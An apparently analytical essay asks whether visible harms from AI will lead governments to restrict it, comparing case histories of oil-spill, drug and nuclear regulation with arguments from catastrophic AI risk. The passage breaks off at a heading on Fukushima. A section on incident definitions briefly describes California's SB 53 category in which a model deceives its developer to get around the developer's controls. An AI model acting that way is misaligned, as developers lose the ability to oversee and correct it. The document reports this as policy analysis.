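# Present harms from AI as grounds for restriction, compared with long-run catastrophic risk

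## The argument and the ideas needed to test it

Governments have begun to restrict artificial intelligence (AI), and people who want them to go further give two kinds of reason. Some point to harm that AI is doing now, such as leaking data, displacing workers, injuring chatbot users and breaking into computer systems. Others point to what more capable systems could do later, including causing human extinction. Here, present harm means damage that deployed or tested AI systems have done, or are doing, to people, firms or institutions. Catastrophic risk means the chance that AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which the result is extinction or permanent ruin.

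People who expect present harm to bring restrictions are making a prediction about politics. Written out, it has four premises:

1. AI systems now in use cause harm that people can see.
2. The harm angers the public.
3. Public anger opens a policy window, meaning a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide.
4. Lawmakers use the window to restrict AI.

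Few people dispute that AI causes some visible harm. It is more doubtful that this harm will lead to restrictions, because that takes several steps, and all of them happening can be unlikely even if each one is likely. If harm led to anger, anger to a policy window, and a policy window to a restriction, each with a 70% chance, only about one harm in three would end in a restriction.

In an August 2026 post called "Warning Shots: A Theory", David Krueger argued that governments could act on AI on a large scale without a warning shot, meaning an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger believable. Krueger is a University of Montreal AI researcher who founded a non-profit that educates the public about AI's risks. He wrote that many people assume governments will wait for a warning shot. One of his reasons for disagreeing was that job loss or other effects on society could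 create the political will to stop AI, without any disaster in which humans lose control of a system. He gave this reason in one sentence, without an example. The essay *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* goes further, predicting that substantial regulation will probably come by default, so campaigners should worry more about its quality than about whether it arrives.

The argument from catastrophic risk is that action should come before the harm, because afterwards may be too late. Much of Krueger's post is a version of this argument. He argued that politicians could usually wait for a disaster because their own lives were not at stake, but that a single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians, and there is no guarantee that a smaller one would come first. He compared AI with nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments understood before anyone had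 set one off. The comparison also partly undercuts his case, since some of those governments went on to build the weapons. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, goes further, arguing that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would give no warning. It adds that any survivable disaster would come from a much weaker system, and that people might well draw the wrong lesson from it. People who argue this way have to persuade others without victims to point to. One reader of Krueger's post raised roughly this objection, saying that people's beliefs are largely emotional and shift when something visceral happens. Some critics add that talk of extinction distracts from harm already under way.

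### How an event becomes a law

The idea of a policy window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who in 1984 described policymaking as three streams. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem stream as the matters competing for officials' attention, the policy stream as proposals already worked out, and the politics stream as the partisan make-up of government, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood as politicians perceive it. A window opens when the streams join, and supporters of a proposal then have a short time to push it through. Anger can move a problem up the agenda and change the mood, but somebody still needs to have a bill ready.

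Officials learn of problems through statistics, feedback on existing programmes, and focusing events, Kingdon's term for crises or disasters that call attention to a problem. Kingdon used the term loosely, and Thomas Birkland (1997) narrowed it in *After Disaster* so that researchers could measure it. Birkland defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of harm to a definable place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. He included the word "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will draw.

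Some AI harms fit that definition much better than others. A breach of a company's computers happens on a particular date to a particular victim, while job losses build up in the statistics over months or years, and it is often hard to say which of them AI caused. DeLeo and colleagues studied a slow harm, COVID-19, and found that it had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the US media without meeting the classic definition of a focusing event. They also found that, when they wrote, it had led to little learning that would carry over to similar hazards. Still, when bad figures pile up fast, as they did with swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, they can reach the agenda much as a sudden disaster does. A steep jump in layoffs might have the same effect.

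Some events, such as school shootings in the United States, draw attention every time but seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on such divisive issues, rival groups flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem to crowd out others. The research they review also suggests that a single event rarely opens a window for policy change, and that windows tend to open after repeated experience of the same problem. Even a new law is weak evidence of policy change, since many laws passed after disasters just give existing institutions more money.

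How serious an event seems also depends on who reports it. Roger Kasperson and colleagues called this the social amplification of risk. Journalists, experts, officials and campaigners who pass on news of a hazard can each make it seem larger or smaller than the physical damage alone would suggest. *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) drew on that literature to list the factors that determine how far an accident changes the rules for a technology. These include lives lost, physical damage, the spread of information, the role of experts in spreading it, and the intensity of media coverage. Most of these factors lie outside the accident itself, so two harms of the same size can have very different political effects.

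### Two oil spills

The United States has come close to running an experiment on these ideas, with two record oil spills twenty-one years apart.

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled almost 11 million gallons of crude oil. A House committee had held the first hearings on a comprehensive oil-spill liability bill about fourteen years earlier. The House had passed such a bill in five Congresses, but it had never become law, chiefly because of a dispute over whether federal law should override the states' cleanup funds. According to the timeline in *30 Years Ago*, published by NOAA, the US government's ocean and weather agency, Representative Walter Jones had introduced the successful bill eight days before the spill. The House passed it that November by 375 votes to 5, both chambers approved the final text unanimously, and President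 George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990. The act required oil companies to plan for spills and shipowners to phase in double-hulled tankers. Birkland credits public outrage at the visible damage with ending the deadlock. Ten more spills on NOAA's list, three of them within two days in June 1989, kept attention on the issue while Congress debated.

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers, and oil poured from the well until July. Christopher Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, puts the spill at 4.9 million barrels, nearly twenty times the size of the Exxon Valdez spill. The Conversation's *BP paid a steep price for the Gulf oil spill* (2020) gives a lower figure of more than 3 million, at least twelve times the Exxon Valdez spill. The House passed several bills in response.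 CBS News reported that one would have set federal standards for well design and for the devices that seal a well when it goes out of control. None of these bills became law. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says* (2012) reports that members of the presidential commission on the spill gave Congress a D. Congress did pass the RESTORE Act in 2012, but it shared BP's penalties with the Gulf states and did not address drilling safety.

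The legal scholar James Isacks notes that the executive branch acted instead. The Obama administration halted new deepwater drilling within weeks, imposed a similar halt when a court blocked the first, and lifted the second in October 2010. It wrote new rules on well design and workplace safety. It also broke up the Minerals Management Service, a single agency that leased offshore areas, collected royalties and policed safety. By October 2011 three agencies had replaced it, including BOEM, which handles leasing. Carrigan judged this most dramatic of the permanent reforms to be largely symbolic, since the staff went on working together much as before. BP paid more than $60 billion, which may deter other companies more than any of the rules. The Trump administration later reversed many of the safety rules.

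The far larger spill of 2010 produced no law like that of 1990, and the state of the policy stream explains much of the difference. In 1989 Congress already had a bill on the problem that the spill exposed. In 2010 the existing proposals for reforming the Minerals Management Service concerned its poor record as a tax collector, and they would have merged functions that the administration now wanted to separate. Congress had hardly looked at offshore safety. Carrigan found that only one of the hearings at which the agency's staff testified between 1996 and 2009 dealt seriously with regulation.

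The politics had changed as well. For *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*, Mulkern (2010) interviewed people who had worked on the 1990 act. They remembered more moderates in both parties, a Republican president who wanted environmental credentials, an industry that supported the final text, and no election in 1989 to cut the work short. In 2010 the midterm elections were months away. The oil industry's trade group, Republicans and some Democrats from oil states opposed the main Senate bill's plan to lift the $75 million limit on liability for spill damages, which the 1990 act had set. Mulkern wrote before the outcome was known, and one interviewee, a former Republican committee counsel, still expected Congress to act.

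Another interviewee, Jerry Taylor of the libertarian Cato Institute, thought that the Gulf spill had produced fewer striking pictures and less alarm. That is hard to reconcile with the figures Carrigan gathered. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March 2010 and more than 200 in May. In Gallup's polls, people who put energy production first outnumbered those who put the environment first by 7 points in March 2010 and trailed them by 16 in May. But the alarm did not last. Newspaper coverage was nearing its old level by August, and by the following March energy production led by 9 points, its widest lead in the poll's history to that date. Public concern had therefore faded within eleven months of the Gulf spill, whereas the 1990 act took almost seventeen months from spill to signature, even though a bill already existed.

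Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most, and they also differed in other ways, such as higher oil prices in 2010. They do show that neither the size of a disaster nor the anger it causes determines what lawmakers do. Carrigan also suggests that a symbolic reform can hold off stronger action until the public's preferences have swung back, so a quick official response may delay a slower law until the public support it needed has gone.

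### Disasters that left no law

Lupo describes the history of high-technology regulation as marked by incidents, and he has good examples. Deaths on American roads, some 50,000 a year by 1966, helped shift policy from teaching drivers to avoid crashes towards making cars that protect people in a crash. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain took offshore safety away from its energy department. Seven air accidents that killed 1,460 people between 1976 and 2001 led to international language tests for pilots and air traffic controllers.

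Each accident on such a list is there because rules followed it, so the list can't show how often accidents lead to rules. Suppose that a hundred disasters produce five laws. A historian who starts from the laws will find a disaster behind every one, even though only 5 percent of the disasters led to a law. Anyone who predicts restrictions from present harm needs that 5 percent figure, but histories of regulation mostly give the share of laws that followed a disaster.

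*Policy Shock* (2017), a collection of ten case studies on offshore oil, nuclear power and finance that includes Carrigan's, acknowledges this selection problem. In its closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they chose cases in which some regulatory change typically followed, because they wanted to study how rules change after a crisis, not whether they do. They name mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that perhaps changed little, and the US Acid Rain Program of 1990 as a regulation that no crisis preceded. Even among their chosen cases, the responses ranged from cosmetic gestures to tighter standards. Birkland's comparison of different types of disaster partly addresses the problem because it includes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had less concrete results than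 the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

### Counting AI incidents

For AI, a full remedy would be a list of harms compiled without regard to what lawmakers did next. Several databases of AI incidents are attempts at such a list. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, uses a broad definition, roughly that an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared this definition with others and found no agreement on whether near misses count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, includes only harm that has happened: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The European Union's AI Act similarly defines the "serious incidents" that companies must report within two to fifteen days, depending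 on the harm.

Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), a "critical safety incident" need not injure anybody. One type occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The legal definitions therefore reflect the split between present harm and catastrophic risk. A European regulator would count harm that has already happened, while a Californian one would also count signs of future harm.

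The totals in Lupo's comparison run to 2022, so they largely predate the mass use of chatbots. The AI Incident Database then held 2,052 reports. The AIAAIC repository, a similar project whose definition also covers events that only might cause harm, held 871 cases. A third collection, Where in the World is AI?, held 430, but it included beneficial uses of AI too. These totals count different things. A report in the AI Incident Database is typically a news article, and many reports can describe one event. Lupo's percentages for that database's incidents by type of technology work out exactly if the total is 149, far fewer than the 2,052 reports. Sidhu and colleagues list unsettled questions that affect any such total, including whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes to a great many people.

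All three collections drew on media coverage, so their counts are a poor measure of how much harm AI does. Journalists prefer bad news, and *Where in the World is AI?* classed 323 of its 430 items as harmful. Members of the public choose what to submit, and the AI Incident Database runs a leaderboard to encourage them. A rising total can therefore reflect more active volunteers, more reporters on the subject, wider use of AI or more dangerous AI. Lupo rated the quality of the databases as moderate and complained of arbitrary entries and classifications. Harm spread thinly over many people, such as a biased screening tool that slightly lowers the chances of each of thousands of applicants, may never be reported.

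The argument from present harm is also hard to test because a count of incidents built from news stories measures attention as well as harm, and attention is one of the effects the argument predicts harm will have. A year may have many recorded incidents and many new laws only because people were watching AI closely.

### Four kinds of restriction and five questions

"Restrict AI" can mean very different things, and four terms keep them apart:

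- A use restriction is a rule on who may use a system or for what, such as an age limit.
- A release restriction blocks, delays or sets conditions on offering a system to the public.
- A development restriction is a rule on training or building a system, whether or not anyone releases it.
- An infrastructure restriction limits the data centres, power or chips that AI needs.

An age limit on chatbots would satisfy the loosest reading of the prediction, but AI companies could keep training larger models. Krueger wrote of the will to stop AI, and only restrictions on development or infrastructure come close to stopping it.

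With no reliable count of harms to work from, the evidence has to come from cases, including some in which harm led to little or nothing. Five questions make them comparable:

1. Who suffered the harm, and how visibly?
2. Was the cause clear?
3. Did a proposal or a legal power stand ready?
4. What did the authorities restrict?
5. Did the restriction last?

The test includes clarity of cause because companies and officials can dispute what caused a harm. Nobody doubted where the oil in Prince William Sound came from, but an employer who cuts staff may credit AI or blame it, whichever is convenient. The test considers existing legal powers alongside proposals because an agency that already has authority can act within weeks, as the Interior Department did in 2010, though the next administration can undo its orders. The same questions apply to restrictions that people seek on catastrophic grounds,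 though in those cases there will usually be no victims yet.

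## Medicines: the drug laws of 1938 and 1962

American drug law is the strongest precedent for the argument from present harm. Twice in twenty-five years, a medicine killed or maimed people while a reform bill was stalled in Congress. Both times, the president signed a much stricter law within a year of doctors identifying the cause. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes this as a familiar story among scholars of regulation, the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event rouses the public and elected officials respond with rules. Both drug laws fit this outline, though not in every detail.

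### A poison sold as an elixir

In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug that worked very well against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and began shipping it in September. Patients, many of them children with sore throats, suffered kidney failure and intense pain. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the deaths at 71 adults and 34 children.

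The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the rest of the drug. They searched thousands of sales slips, and one inspector recovered a bottle from a patient's grave. They and their helpers retrieved all but about six of the 240 gallons. Yet the agency had hardly any legal basis for the search, because selling a toxic drug was not a crime. The 1906 law dealt with adulteration and false labels, and this product's label was false because "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol and the product contained none. Ballentine writes that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have charged the company with anything.

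A bill to replace the 1906 law had by then been before Congress for more than four years. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, by Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the bill's original version, gives the fullest account of it. Patent-medicine makers opposed the bill, as did apple growers who disliked limits on pesticide residues. Publishers feared losing advertising revenue. The Federal Trade Commission, which policed advertising, did not want to share that job with the FDA. The House defeated the bill over this question in 1936, by 190 votes to 70.

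Cavers thought some new law would have passed even without the elixir deaths. The deaths led Congress to add a section on new drugs, which no earlier version of the bill had contained. In 1933 the drafters had kept the FDA to its existing role of catching offenders after the event, and Cavers judged that a licensing system would have been politically impracticable. After the deaths, Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to stop companies from selling a new drug until the government had considered its safety, and the Senate passed it without debate. The House put a fuller version into the main bill, which President Franklin Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938. Most of the act took effect a year later, but the new-drug section applied at once.

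This is good evidence that present harm can do more than speed up a law that was coming anyway. Because of the deaths, a control that the drafters had not dared to propose became uncontroversial within months. But the effect was narrow. In March 1938, with the deaths still recent, Congress left drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, whose usual sanction was an order to stop. In June the House sided with the apple growers, who wanted courts to be able to block the new regulations, though negotiators from the two chambers later softened the provision.

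It is also unclear how much public anger contributed to the result. The deaths certainly distressed people, and one mother wrote to Roosevelt to describe her daughter's death and ask him to prevent more. But Cavers found that the general public knew little or nothing about the bill. In five years the *New York Times* ran one front-page story about it, on a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of it. Cavers blamed the press, perhaps too harshly, but his account suggests that a few legislators, officials and women's organisations used the disaster to advance the bill while most of the country was not following it.

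Other drugs had harmed people without prompting a new law. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, pointed out in 1937 that dinitrophenol was still killing and blinding people, as it had for years. Cinchophen caused fatal liver damage. The elixir killed about a hundred people within weeks, and all of them had taken a single product from one company. Their deaths come close to meeting Birkland's definition of a focusing event.

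### Thalidomide and a bill about prices

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Companies sold it in 46 countries, often for morning sickness, and according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* they advertised it as completely safe. Around 1960, doctors in Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands began to see many babies with missing arms, their hands attached directly to their shoulders. As *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)* recounts, people suspected heredity, pollution and nuclear radiation before the German physician Widukind Lenz linked the defects to thalidomide in November 1961. The link had gone unrecognized for about four years after the drug went on sale, and thousands of children were affected.

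A company called Merrell had applied to sell the drug in the United States. Supervisors at the FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, their newest reviewer, because they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill. It was only her second application, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Under the 1938 act, an application took effect automatically after sixty days unless the government stepped in, but officials could gain time by asking for more information. Kelsey objected that Merrell had not tested the drug adequately, and she was still refusing to approve it when the news came from Germany. Congress had given the FDA the power to refuse applications because of the elixir disaster, and that power largely kept this second disaster out of the country.

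The act did not fully protect patients, because it let companies distribute unapproved drugs for research. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets and gave the drug to about 20,000 patients, 624 of whom were reported to be pregnant. Ten children were born with deformities as a result. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

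Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959. He used hearings to attack high prices, monopoly, misleading advertising and the thin evidence that many medicines worked. The resulting bill was meant partly to lower prices, and *Orphans in the Market* notes that it lacked support in the Senate. In July 1962, Morton Mintz of the *Washington Post* told the story of Kelsey, the "heroine" who had kept a bad drug off the market. President John F. Kennedy gave her a medal in August. Congress unanimously passed a revised bill without most of the provisions on price competition, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

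Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, found in *Reputation and Power*, his history of the FDA, that Kefauver's own subcommittee had leaked Mintz's story to help the bill. Asterisk's review of the book, *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, describes the leak as transforming the debate. Lenz had identified the cause eight months earlier, but that alone had not rescued the bill. Americans were responding mainly to harm in other countries and a narrow escape at home, and they heard about it when they did because the bill's supporters chose the timing.

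### A law about a different problem

The 1962 law, known as the Kefauver-Harris amendments, is best remembered for requiring companies to prove that a drug works. Thalidomide would have passed that test, since it was an effective sedative and relieved morning sickness. It was unsafe, but the 1938 act already required evidence of safety.

Charles Hooper and David Henderson emphasize this mismatch between the disaster and the law in the Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, published in the winter of 2024–25. They cite two drug researchers who believed that the FDA would probably have approved thalidomide even under the 1962 rules, partly because of the strain of rodent used in safety tests. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* also notes that the drug does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice. Kefauver's hearings help explain the mismatch,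 because they had aired complaints about useless medicines long before anyone in Washington was worried about thalidomide. The disaster created an opportunity to pass a proposal that was already prepared.

Other parts of the law did deal with what had gone wrong. Companies now had to satisfy the FDA before testing a drug on people, and the rules for those tests covered patients' consent. The amendments also ended automatic approval for drugs the FDA had not ruled on in time.

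One can also argue that a drug's safety cannot be judged without considering its effectiveness. George Larrick, who ran the FDA, told Congress in 1964 that a dictionary definition of "safety" would have forced insulin off the market. An FDA lawyer similarly told Seidman that thalidomide would be on sale if it cured leukaemia. This is a sound reason to ask whether drugs work, but it does not show that asking would have stopped thalidomide, which seemed both useful and harmless when Merrell applied.

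### Who has to prove what

The two laws moved the burden of proof from the government to the manufacturer. Before 1938 a company could sell a drug without asking the government, and officials who wanted to stop it had to show that the drug was adulterated or mislabelled. After 1938 the company had to submit its safety tests, ingredients, manufacturing methods, samples and proposed labels. The government could refuse an application because the tests were inadequate, without having to show that the drug was dangerous. But if officials did nothing, the company could sell the drug. The 1962 law required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold, and also required the company to prove that the drug was effective.

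In the terms used for AI, the 1938 act restricted release. The 1962 amendments tightened that restriction and added something close to a restriction on development, since companies needed clearance for trials of drugs they might never sell. Proposals to license AI development would similarly shift the burden of proof.

The paperwork for new drugs became a heavy burden. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938 and 430 pages for another in 1958. A contraceptive took 12,370 pages in 1962, and an anaesthetic took about 72,000 in 1968.

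### Fewer new drugs

In 1973 Sam Peltzman, a Chicago school economist, published an estimate of the losses caused by the 1962 amendments. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active substance had not been on the market before. American companies introduced an average of 42 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, a fall of about 60 percent.

To estimate how much of the fall was due to the law, Peltzman fitted a model to the years 1948–1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from earlier demand for medicine, using measures such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then projected the model to later years and compared its predictions with the actual numbers. He concluded that the gap accounted for the whole decline, which he attributed to the amendments.

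Peltzman also looked for the benefit that Congress had intended. If companies had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs, demand for new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned which ones didn't work. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little change. He estimated that having fewer ineffective drugs saved consumers about $100 million a year, but that having fewer new drugs and less information about them cost $300–400 million, and weaker competition about $50 million. By these estimates, consumers were worse off by $250–350 million a year.

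The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had held steady. Peltzman's model had taken the earlier decline into account. Officials also objected to putting a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. Senator Gaylord Nelson pressed Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans were missing, but Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, declined.

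William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and concluded that Americans had lost more than they had gained from their stricter rules. The FDA gave his work more weight, and in 1974 the director of its drugs bureau withdrew the agency's denials that the country lagged behind.

A more serious weakness, which Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas pointed out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, was that Peltzman blamed the law for any decline his model failed to predict. Researchers might have been running out of easy discoveries, or thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious even without a change in the law. Both explanations should also apply to Britain, where regulation was looser until 1971, so the paper used Britain as a comparison. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar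 of research fell about threefold in Britain and about sixfold in the United States.

From this difference they estimated that the amendments multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase. They counted the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation, so the true effect could be larger, but they had only two years of British data from before 1962. The law probably did reduce the supply of new drugs substantially, as Peltzman argued, but it probably didn't cause the whole fall.

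He may also have underestimated the benefit. The expert ratings he used suggested that fewer than 10 percent of new chemical entities were ineffective, both before and after 1962. But when the FDA reviewed the medicines already on sale in 1962, it found about 31 percent ineffective (1,051 of the 3,443 products on which it had reached final decisions by 1984). The two figures are not directly comparable, because the FDA's review included many products that were not new chemical entities. The review still shows that patients had been buying many medicines that did not work.

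### Why the rules lasted

Peltzman thought that Congress should repeal the 1962 amendments. It never did, and an amended version of the 1938 act remains in force.

Carpenter's explanation centres on the FDA's reputation. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), he said the public believed the agency had kept them safe, and he called Kelsey's refusal the most vivid event in building that belief. Officials also worked to build the agency's reputation. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, another review of his book, emphasises how they took opportunities to extend their influence over companies and doctors.

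Visible harm helped to create the rules, and fear of more such harm also protected them. A child injured by an approved drug can appear before a congressional committee, but a patient who dies for want of a drug that nobody developed usually has no idea that it could have existed. Alexander Schmidt, who led the FDA in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held too many hearings on bad approvals to count, but that his staff could not find one on a failure to approve.

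The harm from delay can become visible too. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The public could see people dying of COVID-19 while they waited for a vaccine, which may have made it easier for the FDA to hurry.

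## Nuclear power: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Nuclear power has had three famous accidents, so responses can be compared within a single technology. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had no detectable effect on physical health. The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive fallout across Europe, and the 2011 accident at Fukushima, in Japan, forced mass evacuations. The responses did not follow the severity of the harm. Three Mile Island transformed American regulation, Chernobyl led to two treaties, neither of which restricted reactors, and Fukushima led Germany, some 9,000 kilometres away, to close its whole nuclear industry.

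### A small release and a large response

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor failed, and the reactor shut down automatically. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open, but instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed. No gauge showed how much water covered the core. The operators did not realise that cooling water was escaping. They cut back the emergency supply because the system seemed to be filling up, and part of the core melted.

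The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released very little radiation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem above the usual background. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem, and natural sources in the area give 100–125 a year. The NRC licenses and inspects American reactors, so it had its own record to defend, but researchers at Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh also concluded that the physical effects were negligible. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), reports no injuries or deaths. The clearest harm was mental distress, which was worst among people who lived within five miles of the plant or had preschool children.

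About 140,000 people left the area anyway. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, attributes the alarm to intense media coverage, conflicting official statements and later revelations of safety violations. It also mentions that *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had coincidentally opened twelve days before the accident.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. Its report, published that October, criticised the operators' training, the plant's management and the NRC itself. The NRC then tightened its requirements for equipment, operator training, staffing and emergency planning. It stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, expanding a programme that had begun before the accident. The agency could do most of this under its existing powers, so these reforms,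 unlike the drug laws, did not have to wait for Congress.

The industry also began to police itself. In December 1979 the companies that ran reactors set up and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO wrote operating standards, inspected plants and compared their performance, so managers of a badly run plant had to answer to their peers. Companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. INPO still exists, and its standards go beyond the legal minimum. It is a good example of present harm causing lasting reform, although it had no power to stop anyone from building a reactor.

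American reactors became more reliable. They produced less than 60 percent of their potential output around 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s. Better training and closer inspection probably contributed, as did the financial pressure on companies to keep expensive plants running.

### The orders that had already stopped

People often blame Three Mile Island for ending the growth of American nuclear power. The Option Space, for example, counts the cancellation of many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984, and the lack of new approvals until 2012, among the accident's consequences.

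The timing of the orders suggests that the Three Mile Island accident played a smaller role. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, but only 13 from 1975 to 1978. They had also cancelled about 40 planned reactors before the accident. Growth in electricity demand had slowed after the 1973 oil shock, while high interest rates and rising construction costs had made reactors a poor investment. After the accident, utilities ordered none for about three decades, and they cancelled about 50 between 1980 and 1984. They eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

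The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cannot have caused the collapse in reactor orders, which began in 1975. It may well have added to the later cancellations, since the new safety requirements delayed plants under construction and made them more expensive, and it may also have prevented a recovery in orders. But many of the projects that utilities abandoned in the early 1980s were already in trouble, and nobody can say how many would have survived without the accident.

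The government did not stop the nuclear industry from expanding after the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC paused new operating licences for most of a year, then resumed issuing them. The number of working reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to more than 110 in 1990 as utilities finished plants they had already started. The accident changed how companies had to build and run reactors, but new projects had already become much rarer for economic reasons. Citing Three Mile Island as proof that a frightening accident can halt a technology therefore overstates the accident's effect.

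### Two treaties in five months

On 26 April 1986 an explosion destroyed the fourth reactor at Chernobyl. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months, and estimates of eventual cancer deaths vary widely. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people at first and resettled another 210,000 after 1990. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, detected high radiation two days after the explosion and Sweden demanded an explanation. Soviet officials did not give a full account until late August.

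The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and monitors the peaceful use of nuclear technology, adopted two conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion. One requires a country to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that could send radiation across its borders. The other sets out how countries ask for and give help in a nuclear emergency.

The Option Space compared Chernobyl with Three Mile Island, the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19 to find out when warning shots lead to international agreements. It identified five conditions:

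- A trusted institution already exists that can bring countries together and draft a treaty.
- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments have political reasons to cooperate.
- A workable solution is available.

Chernobyl met all of these conditions. Fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany, and investigators could trace it to one Soviet reactor. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, so the Cold War rivals did not have to agree on who would host the talks. The agency employed nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft treaties. Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of greater openness, together with pressure from abroad, gave Soviet leaders a reason to take part.

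Much of the text had also already been written. In 1984 and 1985 the IAEA had published non-binding guidelines on emergency assistance and on reporting accidents whose effects might cross borders, and negotiators started from these. As with the oil-spill bill of 1989, the disaster turned an existing proposal into law.

The treaties were easier to agree on because they required little. Governments had to share information, and the treaties arranged for mutual help, but they set no safety standards and closed no reactors. The Soviet Union restarted two of the three surviving reactors at Chernobyl before the end of 1986, and Ukraine did not shut down the last of the three until December 2000. Reactor operators later created the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international version of INPO, but its reviews also depended on cooperation. Individual countries imposed the toughest restrictions.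 Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and by 1990 Italy had closed all its nuclear plants.

The other cases in The Option Space's comparison help show what the five conditions can explain. Three Mile Island did little harm outside Pennsylvania and exposed failings that the United States could correct alone, so it produced no treaty. COVID-19 spread worldwide, but governments disagreed about its origin and competed for vaccines. The World Health Organization's members took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which they adopted in 2025 without the United States and without direct means of enforcement.

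Of the four cases, the ozone treaty is the hardest to reconcile with the view that governments need visible victims before they act. Chemists warned in 1974 that industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and manufacturers resisted regulation for about a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which has since phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances relative to 1990. The hole showed that the danger was growing, but few people could point to an injury it had caused. According to The Option Space, it mattered that the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and come to support regulation. A catastrophic threat can therefore lead to strong restrictions before mass harm occurs, at least when the industry can profit from the alternative.

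Four cases cannot establish which of the five conditions are necessary, especially since The Option Space derived the conditions from the same cases. It acknowledges that the conditions overlap and calls them a rough map rather than a predictive model.

### Fukushima and the German exit

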